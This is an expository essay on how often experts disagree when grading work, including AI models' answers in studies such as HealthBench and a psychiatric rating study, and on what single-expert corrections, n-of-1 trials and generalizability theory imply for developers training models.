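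The index somewhat predicts accuracy when people are trying to hit the right target. In tests on tasks with known answers, the rank correlation between the index and accuracy was 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 among 12 experienced golfers putting at a mark on a mat. The golfers' closeness to the group's average putt correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89, presumably because golfers all aim at the same visible mark and their errors tend to cancel out.

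A developer with one expert and no outcome data can easily use the index to rule people out, because an expert who scores badly on a fair sample of cases cannot be a precise judge of them. Harshness does not affect the score, since subtracting two points from every grade leaves both variances unchanged. An expert can therefore score well while applying any standard, or while being completely wrong.

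### The expert who is right when everyone else is wrong

Suppose ten physicians each grade the same 100 answers. All ten grade 80 of them correctly. The other 20 recommend a drug that nine physicians consider safe and the tenth considers dangerous, so nine pass those answers and one fails them. If the drug is safe, the tenth physician has graded 80 answers correctly and the others all 100. If it is dangerous, the reverse is true. The grades are the same in both cases, so percentage agreement, kappa and every other agreement measure are too. The tenth physician agrees with each colleague on 80% of the answers, whether this physician is the best grader of the ten or the worst.

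The other tools in this field do no better without outside evidence. *Noise* would class the tenth physician's differences from the others as stable pattern noise, along with those of the doctor who sends every farmer for an angiogram. The Weiss and Shanteau index would give the physician a high score for consistency in either case. A test that treated consensus as the truth, as the EEG studies did, would count 20 errors. Only a method like that of Chan and colleagues, which uses patients' later outcomes, could identify superior skill.

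An expert who disagrees with most of their peers can be right. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, when specialists generally blamed acid and stress. If a panel of gastroenterologists had measured agreement at the time, Marshall and Warren would have been outliers, but they were right and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

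Cases in which a lone dissenter is right are also rare, and how rare depends on whether the majority reached its view independently. Suppose ten physicians are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and neither answer is more likely at the outset. If they split nine to one, the odds that the dissenter is right are (0.2/0.8)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. But if the nine all learned their answer from the same textbook, they count as one opinion, and if the textbook is also right 80% of the time, the odds are even. If the dissenter has studied the drug in question closely and is right 95% of the time, the odds are nearly five to one in the dissenter's favour.

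So the number of experts who share an opinion is weak evidence until one knows where their opinions came from. The dissenter's reasons help, which is another advantage of written criticism over a score. If the dissenter writes "This drug raises potassium in people with kidney disease" rather than just "I would never prescribe this", a pharmacologist can look up the claim or check it against patient records. To find out which of two experts is more accurate, a developer needs evidence only on the cases where they disagree, which here are 20 answers out of 100, all about one drug.

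When competent experts disagree about values, there may be no such evidence. The tenth physician might accept that the drug is safe for most people but think that one serious reaction outweighs relief for a thousand others. Patient records can show how often the reaction occurs, but not whether the physician is right to weigh it that way, and greater diagnostic skill doesn't give anyone special authority to decide that.

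## How often experts disagree, by profession

Real experts disagree more often, and about more kinds of case, than in the example of ten physicians who disagree about only one drug. Researchers have measured disagreement in enough professions to give a developer a rough idea of how often a second expert would agree with the first.

Some of these studies concern ordinary professional work. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026), Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues asked doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written psychiatric cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025), Kücking, Hübner and Busch asked health professionals whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, the softening of skin that has stayed wet too long. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work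 disability* (2019), Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues had Swiss psychiatrists estimate how much work people claiming disability benefits could still do. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill at resolving conflicts and managing projects. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI specialists rated how far AI could automate various tasks. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same sample of papers in 2014 and again in 2021.

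In other studies, experts graded the work of AI models, which is closer to what a correcting expert does. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses physicians' verdicts on answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. Lawyers and finance professionals did similar grading for *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations compared finished pieces of work for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks. Three psychiatrists rated AI answers to people in distress for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026).

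| Study | Task | Experts | Possible verdicts | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boberg and colleagues | Diagnose nine written psychiatric cases | 1,038 doctors, up to two cases each | 30 diagnoses | 55%; alpha 0.48 |
| Kücking and colleagues | Spot maceration in 30 wound photographs | 481 health professionals | Yes or no | Kappa 0.391 |
| Kunz and colleagues | Rate claimants' capacity for alternative work | 19 and 35 psychiatrists, four per claimant | 0 to 100% | ICC 0.43 and 0.44 |
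| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Score conversations for workplace skills | Two per conversation | A score, or none | Kappa 0.45 to 0.64 |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Rate how far AI can automate tasks | 52 AI specialists, at least two per task | Rating scales | Alpha 0.539 and 0.511 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | Review 166 papers | Two committees | Accept or reject | 74%; kappa 0.33 |
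| NeurIPS 2021 | Review 882 papers | Two committees | Accept or reject | 77% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Judge whether medical answers meet a criterion | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Yes or no | 77.5%; kappa about 0.36 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Judge whether legal and financial answers meet criteria | Two per task, 101 tasks | Yes or no | Kappa 0.589 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare pieces of professional work | Professionals from 44 occupations | Which is better | 71% |
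| *MKA* | Check factual, numerical and structural criteria | Three per criterion | Yes or no | 99.8%; kappa 0.996 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Rate 360 mental-health answers on eight factors | Three psychiatrists | 1 to 5 | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 |

The kappas for HealthBench and NeurIPS follow from the published pass rates and counts.

### Why the coefficients do not rank the professions

The doctors who diagnosed psychiatric cases agreed 55% of the time and HealthBench's physicians 77.5%, yet the psychiatric study has the higher coefficient. This happens because the psychiatric study offered many more possible verdicts. With 30 diagnoses to choose from, two doctors would match by chance on only 13% of cases. HealthBench's physicians had two options and said that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would match by chance on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. (OpenAI's own analysis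 put agreement between physicians lower, at 55% to 75%.)

More categories also give experts more ways to differ, so changing the number of categories can raise or lower kappa. Merging two categories raises kappa if experts often confuse them and lowers it if experts easily tell them apart. Boberg and colleagues counted subtypes of schizophrenia as one diagnosis and acknowledge that this kind of grouping increased agreement.

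Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, even when the judges' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two physicians each classify 90% of dangerous answers and 90% of safe answers correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the answers whatever the mix. If half the answers are dangerous, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only a tenth are dangerous, each physician calls 18% of the answers dangerous, chance agreement rises to 70%, and kappa falls to 0.39.

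When one verdict is rare, a high overall rate of agreement can hide a great deal of disagreement about that verdict. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, organised by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, two committees reviewed the same papers. They agreed on 74% of them, accepting 22 and rejecting 101. But the first committee accepted another 22 that the second rejected, and the second accepted 21 that the first rejected, so a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. The 2021 experiment gave nearly the same result. Similarly, two physicians who each flag 5% of a model's answers as dangerous will agree on at least 90% of the answers even if they never flag the same one.

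Researchers also choose which cases to include. *MKA* reports almost perfect agreement, but only after its developers filtered the criteria down to factual, quantitative and structural points, such as whether a figure is correct. This is useful evidence that experts can agree on facts, but little evidence of how often the same experts would agree on whether a report was persuasive.

Verbal labels for the coefficients are even less helpful. Kücking and colleagues call their kappa of 0.391 "fair", but it would be "poor" on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use. In psychiatry, the thresholds for favourable labels have also fallen. Boberg and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1970s considered a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7, whereas 0.40 to 0.59 counted as good in the field trials for the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual. Those trials found a kappa of 0.46 for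 schizophrenia and 0.28 for depression.

### Which cases divide experts

In the psychiatric study, diagnoses varied far more by case than by doctor. One case described bipolar disorder, and 94% of doctors recognised it. Another described schizotypal disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia. Only 38% gave that diagnosis, while 21% chose autism, 13% chose schizophrenia, and the rest chose other conditions. Two randomly chosen doctors would agree about 88% of the time on the bipolar case and about 22% of the time on the schizotypal one, so an overall rate of 55% is far from the rate for either case.

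Doctors with 15 or more years of practice agreed with each other no more than those with fewer than five. Psychiatrists agreed slightly more than trainees (an alpha of 0.50 against 0.45), but that difference could easily be chance.

In the wound study, years of work experience also made no difference to accuracy once Kücking and colleagues had accounted for other characteristics, but a relevant qualification did. People trained in dermatology or certified in wound care had a kappa of 0.531 and were right 85% of the time, compared with 0.277 and 73% for everyone else. Confidence predicted accuracy too, though only modestly.

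The wound photographs should have been easy, because one specialist picked pictures in which the answer looked clear and the researchers kept only those on which five other specialists all agreed. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like error. If everyone made mistakes independently at the measured rates, kappa would be about 0.50 in the qualified group and 0.23 in the other, only slightly below the actual figures. But the right answers came from specialists with the same training as the qualified group, so some of that group's advantage may reflect shared habits.

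One panel of physicians sorted HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and other physicians graded the answers. The graders disagreed on 28% of cases where the question lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that this explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result still suggests a simple precaution: physicians can write down their assumptions when they correct an answer. If someone asks about ibuprofen without mentioning other medicines, one physician may imagine a healthy runner and another a patient on warfarin. A correction is much easier to interpret when the physician has recorded that assumption.

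### Agreement on written criteria

Written criteria, the usual remedy for disagreement, don't guarantee that experts will agree. For PRBench, experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each legal or financial task, and were told that each criterion should test one thing and have an answer most readers would agree on. Two experts then marked which criteria two models' answers met, and their kappa was only 0.589. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, experts did no better after several rounds of comparing their scores and discussing the differences.

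Akyürek and colleagues also report that experts who reviewed the criteria agreed with 93.9% of them. Endorsing a colleague's finished list is easier than arriving at the same list alone, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) comes closer to testing whether experts would have chosen the same criteria. Experts who wrote marking schemes independently used 10.7 criteria on average, and two schemes for the same question typically differed by 3.6 items. When people graded the same answers, 46.7% of the paired scores fell within ten percentage points of each other.

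GDPval's graders compared whole pieces of work, often spending more than an hour on each comparison, and considered style and layout as well as accuracy. They agreed 71% of the time. Random choices between two documents would agree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, ignoring ties. A grader's preference for one legal memo over another doesn't by itself show whether they found a legal error in the rejected memo or just disliked its headings.

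### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues found the lowest agreement among these studies and also did the most to find out why experts disagreed. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 360 answers.

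Three psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. Each then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. The factors were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness, severity of harm, likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the model's limits and recommended professional help.

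The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556. Disagreement was greater on the more dangerous subjects. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The researchers say the panel disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

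The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was lenient towards answers that avoided harm. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. Expert C wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and to be open about how little information a model has about the user.

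These differences were clearest on boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree because they hold coherent but conflicting clinical philosophies, so longer calibration or a larger panel would not resolve the disagreement. This is fairly convincing for boundaries, where Expert C stated a rule that accounts for nearly all of C's scores. Fatigue or confusion could not explain those scores.

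Even there, the wording of the scale probably contributed. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", so C was arguably following the instructions more closely than A. The description of a 2 combines having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither score, so each psychiatrist had to decide which part of the description mattered more. They may have decided according to their values, but a clearer scale could have spared them that decision.

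The evidence is weaker for the other seven factors. There was only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so the effect of the philosophy can't be separated from that psychiatrist's personal habits. Testing the claim would take several psychiatrists of each philosophy, to see whether they agreed with one another. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in their own ratings. The researchers used the interviews to explain the patterns in the scores, but people can often give a coherent account of their judgements afterwards, whether or not it guided them at the time.

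Expert C gave the highest average scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. The researchers interpret this as C seeing the most danger, but on their published scale 5 is the safest score. If C used the scale as published, C considered the answers safer than the other experts did. If C read it in reverse, part of the disagreement comes from that mistake.

The coefficients also make the conflict look more extreme than it was. An ICC depends on how much the answers differ, and all three psychiatrists considered most of these answers fairly safe, so even modest differences between raters could produce a low figure. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. Alpha can also be negative when one rater is consistently harsher or more lenient than the others. It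 compares the ratings within each answer with pairs of ratings drawn at random from the whole study. The gap between C and the others is present in every answer's ratings, but some random pairs both come from C and so don't include it. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists did not generally rank the answers in opposite orders.

The task was also artificial, because psychiatrists normally ask questions, watch the patient's expression and arrange to meet again. Expert B said that raters had to imagine who was receiving each answer and might imagine different people, as HealthBench's graders may have done when a question lacked information. This limits what the study can show about psychiatry more than what it can show about corrections, because an expert who corrects a general model also judges isolated text for a stranger. Three competent psychiatrists can clearly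 apply different standards to the same answer, but it is still unknown how much of their disagreement would remain with better instructions and a larger panel.

Higher agreement is possible on similar material. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), Reese, Haimes and colleagues had two people without clinical training apply seven yes-or-no criteria to 64 AI answers to users with psychosis. Their kappa was 0.80. They could agree because clinicians had helped to write the criteria and had already settled the hardest questions. One of these criteria counts any practical advice beyond a referral against the answer, whereas the usefulness scale in the study by Jafari and colleagues gives its top score to a tailored step-by-step plan. Two teams using these different standards could each reach excellent internal agreement and still train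 their models to do opposite things.

### Training psychiatrists to rate alike

Two Swiss studies, RELY 1 and RELY 2, tested whether more standardisation would make psychiatrists agree more. In both, one psychiatrist interviewed each claimant and three others watched a video of the interview. All four then estimated the claimant's capacity for work as a percentage, both for their last job and for alternative work. The psychiatrists in RELY 1 had limited training and gave their ratings more than a year after it, on average. Those in RELY 2 had twice as many hours of training, including practice in applying the same rating rules, and gave their ratings about six weeks after it.

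The table divides the variance in the ratings by source. The row for psychiatrists shows level noise, which is differences in their overall strictness, and the remainder is mainly pattern noise.

| Source of variance | Last job, RELY 1 | Last job, RELY 2 | Alternative work, RELY 1 | Alternative work, RELY 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 263 (24%) | 76 (7%) | 88 (8%) | 50 (7%) |
| Claimants | 414 | 495 | 457 | 292 |
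| Remainder | 415 | 493 | 515 | 328 |
| ICC | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

For the last job, the share of the variance due to differences in psychiatrists' strictness fell from 24% in RELY 1 to 7% in RELY 2. The ICC rose a little, but its margins of error were so wide (0.19 to 0.55 in RELY 1 and 0.29 to 0.61 in RELY 2) that Kunz and colleagues concluded reliability had not changed.

Both results can be true because differences in strictness accounted for only part of the disagreement. If training had removed all of those differences from RELY 1 and changed nothing else, the ICC would have risen only to 414 / (414 + 415) = 0.50. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about which claimants were more able to work, and the training did not reduce that disagreement.

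For alternative work, all three sources of variance shrank by roughly 40%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Different psychiatrists' ratings of the same claimant became closer, with the share of pairs within 25 percentage points of each other rising from 62% to 74%. Five of the 30 claimants in RELY 1 had received both a 0% and a 100%, but nobody did in RELY 2. However, the ratings of different claimants also became more alike, so the psychiatrists were no better at telling them apart. The change is still an improvement for a claimant whose benefits depend on the percentage, because less depends on which psychiatrist they see.

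The comparison was not randomised, and 15 of the 40 people in RELY 2 were claimants from RELY 1 whose interviews the researchers had rated most highly. The training may therefore account for less of the difference between the studies than it appears to. In both studies, the psychiatrists rated their certainty at more than 7 out of 10.

HealthBench also suggests that adjusting for strictness may achieve little. Differences in how readily individual physicians passed answers explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and leaving out the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For the EEG readers, by contrast, one shared ranking with a personal cut-off for each reader reproduced most verdicts. Before adjusting an expert's cut-off, a developer therefore needs to know whether strictness explains that expert's disagreements with colleagues.

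### What a disagreement rate implies for one expert

A model that perfectly reproduced one expert's verdicts would agree with a second expert exactly as often as the first expert does. For a typical pair of experts, that would be about 78% of the time on HealthBench's cases and 71% on GDPval's. More corrections from the same expert cannot raise that limit, although a particular expert may agree with colleagues more often than average.

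A disagreement rate also puts a lower limit on error. If a question has one right answer, two experts who disagree cannot both be right, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. The doctors in the psychiatric study disagreed 45% of the time, so on average they must have been wrong in at least 22.5% of their diagnoses. Compared with the diagnoses that the researchers and senior colleagues had settled on in advance, they were wrong 34% of the time, which is above the minimum because two doctors can both be wrong.

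The disagreement rate does not show which expert is wrong. On one case, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% diagnosed schizophrenia, the intended answer. If the case's writers were right, a developer whose expert chose obsessive-compulsive disorder would have taught the model an error, even though many other doctors agreed with that expert. Boberg and colleagues do not, however, treat their reference diagnoses as the final truth.

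Later events can sometimes be used to check experts' judgements. When Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 NeurIPS papers several years later, they found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations for the accepted papers, but they did find one for the rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but they gave the organisers information about the reviewers' judgement that a third committee could not have provided.

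No later event will show how often a model should remind people that it is not a professional. A developer who relies on expert C's corrections may get a model that says so to every distressed user, and one who relies on expert A's may get a model that seldom does.

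## What repeated data from one person can and cannot show

A developer with only one expert can still ask for more corrections. A thousand corrections from a physician will show far more about that physician's standard than ten would, but what they show about anyone else's is less clear. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem, because doctors often need to know whether a treatment works for a particular patient.

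### Trials with one patient

Doctors usually test whether a drug helps a particular patient by prescribing it and seeing whether the patient improves. Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues warned in *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986) that this method is very susceptible to bias. Some patients would have recovered anyway, and people who expect a drug to help often feel better after taking anything. They proposed instead a randomised trial with a single participant, which they called an "N of 1" trial.

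*The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient whose asthma was poorly controlled despite several medicines. His doctors wanted to know whether one of them, theophylline, was helping. He took theophylline in some periods and a placebo in others, and kept a diary of his symptoms. After two pairs of periods, he ended the trial because he was sure of the answer. The doctors then looked up which pills he had taken when, and learned that he had been much worse on theophylline. Without it, his asthma stayed under better control, even on a lower dose of steroids.

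A typical n-of-1 trial has five steps:

1. The doctor and patient choose an outcome that matters to the patient, such as breathlessness on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. A pharmacist prepares the drug and an identical-looking placebo. Neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which until the end.
3. The patient takes each of them for one period, in random order, and then does the same again at least once. With three pairs of periods, there are 2³ = 8 possible orders.
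4. The doctor allows for a washout, the time that the previous treatment takes to wear off. This can mean leaving a gap between periods or recording the outcome only towards the end of each one.
5. The analysis subtracts the placebo result from the drug result within each pair and averages the differences.

Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, analyzes simulated data for 12 asthma patients who each try treatments A and B. The outcome is how much air a patient can blow out in one second. Patient 1 blows out 292, 160 and 219 ml more on B than on A, an average of 224 ml. Patient 2's differences are −20, 275 and −1 ml, an average of 85 ml. Noise alone gives a single difference a standard deviation of about 158 ml, so an average of three has a standard error of 158/√3 = 91 ml. The 95% confidence interval for patient 1 runs from about 34 to 413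 ml, so this patient probably does better on B. For patient 2 it runs from about −105 to 274 ml, so three differences aren't enough to tell which treatment works better.

N-of-1 trials suit lasting conditions and drugs that start and stop working quickly. They can't test a cure, because a cured patient has no symptoms left for the next period. In the first two years of a service at McMaster University, Guyatt's group completed 57 of these trials and got a definite answer for 88% of the patients, and 39% of the doctors changed their treatment plans. The service later closed as interest faded. Researchers who compared n-of-1 trials with ordinary care generally found no convincing benefit.

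### Muscle pain and statins

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because they believe the drugs make their muscles hurt. In *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021) ran n-of-1 trials with 200 British patients who had stopped for this reason or were considering it. Each patient was due to spend three two-month periods on a statin and three on a placebo, in random order and without knowing which they were taking. Patients rated their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 every day in the last week of each period, which left about seven weeks for the previous treatment to wear off.

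The 151 patients with usable data for both treatments had an average muscle symptom score of 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the placebo. After adjusting for how many periods each patient completed, the researchers estimated that the statin changed the score by −0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14. So for people like these, the average effect on muscle symptoms is close to zero.

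Patients who finished also received their own results. Of 113 patients, 17 had scored at least one point worse on the statin, and the researchers told them that it might be contributing to their symptoms. They told the other 96 that it probably wasn't. A few patients can have real side effects even when the average difference is near zero, so the 17 had reason to pay more attention to their own scores than to the average. However, with only three periods on each treatment, some of them may have scored that much worse by chance.

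A trial of one patient supports a conclusion about that patient, at that dose and time of life. If the only participant had been one of the 17, nobody could have inferred that statins generally cause muscle pain, even if the trial had lasted ten years and left no doubt about that patient.

A statistical model that pools many such trials gives each patient their own true effect and estimates both the average effect and how much patients differ around it. In Senn's simulated data, the variance of the 12 patients' averages is 9,895, and noise alone would produce about 10,000. The patients therefore show little sign of responding differently, and the overall average of about 195 ml is a better guess for patient 2's true effect than patient 2's own average of 85 ml. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) describes the general rule that a doctor should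 use the average from other patients when nothing is known about how a new patient responds, can ignore the other patients after a very long trial on the new one, and should otherwise use a weighted average of the two.

A trial of one patient, however long, cannot show how much patients differ from one another. Even in a pooled trial, the patients are not a random sample of any definite population, and Senn warns that the usual calculation therefore understates the uncertainty. The same problem arises with a panel of experts if the developer chose them because they were available.

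### When one person is enough to learn about everyone

Some of the most durable findings in psychology come from studies of very few people. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting in the nineteenth century by testing only himself. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend this tradition against journals that reject small samples as unreliable. Published studies in vision science often have two or three participants, each doing a very large number of trials, and the field seems to have avoided the replication failures seen in social psychology.

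Smith and Little explain that these researchers treat each participant as a separate replication of the experiment. They simulated a study with four people, each contributing 400 response times per condition. Testing each person separately detected a real effect more than 90% of the time. A test on the group average did about as well when all four people had the effect, but its success rate fell to about 30% when one of them didn't. Averages can also create patterns that no individual shows. If people learn something suddenly but at different moments, the group's average performance rises in a smooth curve.

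This is a good argument for measuring each person thoroughly, but a weaker one for measuring only one person. A study with six participants has six replications, and if the effect appears in only four, the researcher knows that people differ. Smith and Little also accept that estimating a population's average requires larger samples.

Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, made a more radical case in neuropsychology, where researchers study people with brain damage to learn how healthy minds work. He argued that only single-patient studies support valid inferences from brain damage to the healthy mind. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017) explain in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* that this argument assumes that the mind has separate components, that brain damage can knock out one and spare the rest, and that the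 damaged system is otherwise unchanged. The most important assumption here is universality, which holds that everyone's mind has roughly the same components to begin with.

Given universality, a single patient can refute a theory. After brain damage, people who can't read made-up words aloud usually also have trouble with the sounds of speech, such as picking out the first sound of a spoken word. Some researchers concluded that the trouble with sounds causes the reading problem. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describe a patient, H.B., who had severe trouble with sounds but read made-up words normally. If the theory is that trouble with sounds always causes the reading problem, H.B. disproves it. In the same way, one competent physician who passes an answer disproves the claim that all competent physicians would fail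 it, but neither case can show what is usual.

In 1564 the Italian surgeon Leonardo Botallo mistook an unusual feature for a normal one. He announced that he had found a passage between the two sides of the heart, but he had seen a structure that is normal before birth and usually disappears afterwards. Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, use his story as a warning to neuropsychologists. In a study they describe, most people who tried to mark the middle of a horizontal line put the mark slightly too far left, but three put it too far right. In those three, a brain pathway involved in attention was larger on the left side, the opposite of the usual pattern. A researcher who had tested only one of those three would have got the direction of the error wrong for nearly everybody else.

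Smith and Little, and Caramazza, were interested in mechanisms that people share. Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve is famous for its shape, and nobody needs to assume that other people forget at exactly his rate. Vision scientists even try to remove personal differences before they start, by adjusting the contrast of an image to each observer's threshold, so that they can study what happens without that variation.

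An expert's standard is much more like the threshold than the curve. A single pharmacologist could discover how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, and the finding would apply to everyone, but how many warnings an answer should contain depends on who is judging. A thousand corrections can measure one physician's preference exactly without showing what other physicians prefer. The EEG readers did largely share a ranking, but the researchers could discover this only by comparing eight of them, because one reader's data would have looked much the same if the others had ranked the waves quite differently.

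### How much a thousand ratings are worth

In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues published generalizability theory, a method for splitting the variance of a set of ratings by source and then predicting how large the error would be with a different number of raters or items.

Suppose that a developer wants to know how good a model's answers are on average, in the opinion of competent experts generally. R experts each rate the same N answers. If the experts and the answers are random samples of those the developer cares about, the error variance of the mean score is

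V(expert)/R + V(item)/N + V(residual)/(R × N)

V(expert) is level noise, the variance in experts' severity. V(item) is the variance in answer quality, which matters because the developer has only a sample of answers. V(residual) is mainly pattern noise.

The table uses made-up values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 for the three variances. Every row has 1,000 ratings in total, and the standard error is the square root of the sum of the three terms.

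| Experts | Answers each expert rates | V(expert)/R | V(item)/N | V(residual)/(R × N) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2000 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0008 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0008 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0500 | 0.0008 | 0.23 |

Replacing one expert with five cuts the error by more than half without requiring more ratings. The error rises again when the ratings are divided among too many experts, because 100 experts who rate only ten answers each see too little of what the model does.

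With one expert, nearly all the error comes from V(expert)/R, and R stays at 1 however many answers the expert rates. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.45, and a million answers would still leave it at √0.20, or about 0.45.

The developer wouldn't notice the problem from the expert's own scores. The usual standard error for those 1,000 scores is √0.0013, or about 0.04, because it leaves out V(expert). That figure is correct if the developer only wants to know what this expert thinks of the model's answers on average, as a product team with a benevolent dictator may. For a general model, it understates the error about twelvefold.

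How much this matters depends on how far experts differ in severity, which varies widely between studies. V(expert) is 13% of the total variance in the made-up example, but it was 2.4% among HealthBench's physicians and 24% in the first Swiss study's ratings for claimants' last job. If the total variance were still 1.5, the lowest error a single expert could reach would be about 0.19 with the HealthBench share and 0.60 with the Swiss share.

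When raters barely differ, using only one can be better. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* analyses a test in which raters scored people's work on several tasks. Differences in raters' severity contributed a variance of just 0.003, compared with 0.493 from differences in which tasks suited which people. Three raters scoring five tasks gave a reliability of 0.73 for telling people apart, while one rater scoring ten tasks gave 0.82 with a third fewer ratings. However, establishing that one rater was enough required scores from several raters.

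The formula leaves out errors that all the experts share, and adding more of the same experts does not remove them.

### Comparing two models

One expert is more useful for comparing two models than for giving a model an absolute score, and developers often care more about the comparison. An n-of-1 trial similarly compares treatments within one patient, so it doesn't matter that some patients have higher blood pressure than others. Araujo and colleagues point out that this comparison removes such general differences but leaves any difference in how that patient responds to the treatments.

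An expert's score for a model is made up in the same way:

score = quality + severity + leaning + noise

Leaning is how much this expert favours or disfavours one model in particular. When the same expert rates models A and B, severity appears in both scores and cancels:

score(B) − score(A) = [quality(B) − quality(A)] + [leaning(B) − leaning(A)] + noise

Suppose physicians would on average give model A 6 out of 10 and model B 7. A severe physician who takes a point off everything gives them 5 and 6, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But if this physician also hates bulleted lists, and B uses them so often that it loses another 1.5 points, B gets 4.5 and ranks below A. Having this physician rate more answers reduces the random error but not the bias, so after 10,000 answers the developer would be very confident of the wrong ranking.

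Training on an expert's rankings has the same strength and weakness. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. An expert's general severity therefore doesn't harm the reward model. But a preference for certain kinds of answer does affect it, and reinforcement learning then pushes the main model further in that direction. Developers should worry more about an expert with strong tastes than about one who seems too strict.

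A physician's severity cancels out of a comparison between two models only if it stays the same for both. If the physician grades all of model A's answers in the morning and all of model B's after a long clinic, B may score lower because the physician is tired.

### Checks with one expert and checks with two

The n-of-1 design can prevent this and also measure what the expert values. If a developer wants to know how much the physician cares about listing the signs of bleeding, they can prepare 100 answers, each in a version with the list and a version without it, and randomly choose which version of each the physician scores first. The physician scores the other version a few weeks later, after a washout period that lets memory of the first fade. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average difference has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2 points,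 which is precise enough to detect a preference of half a point.

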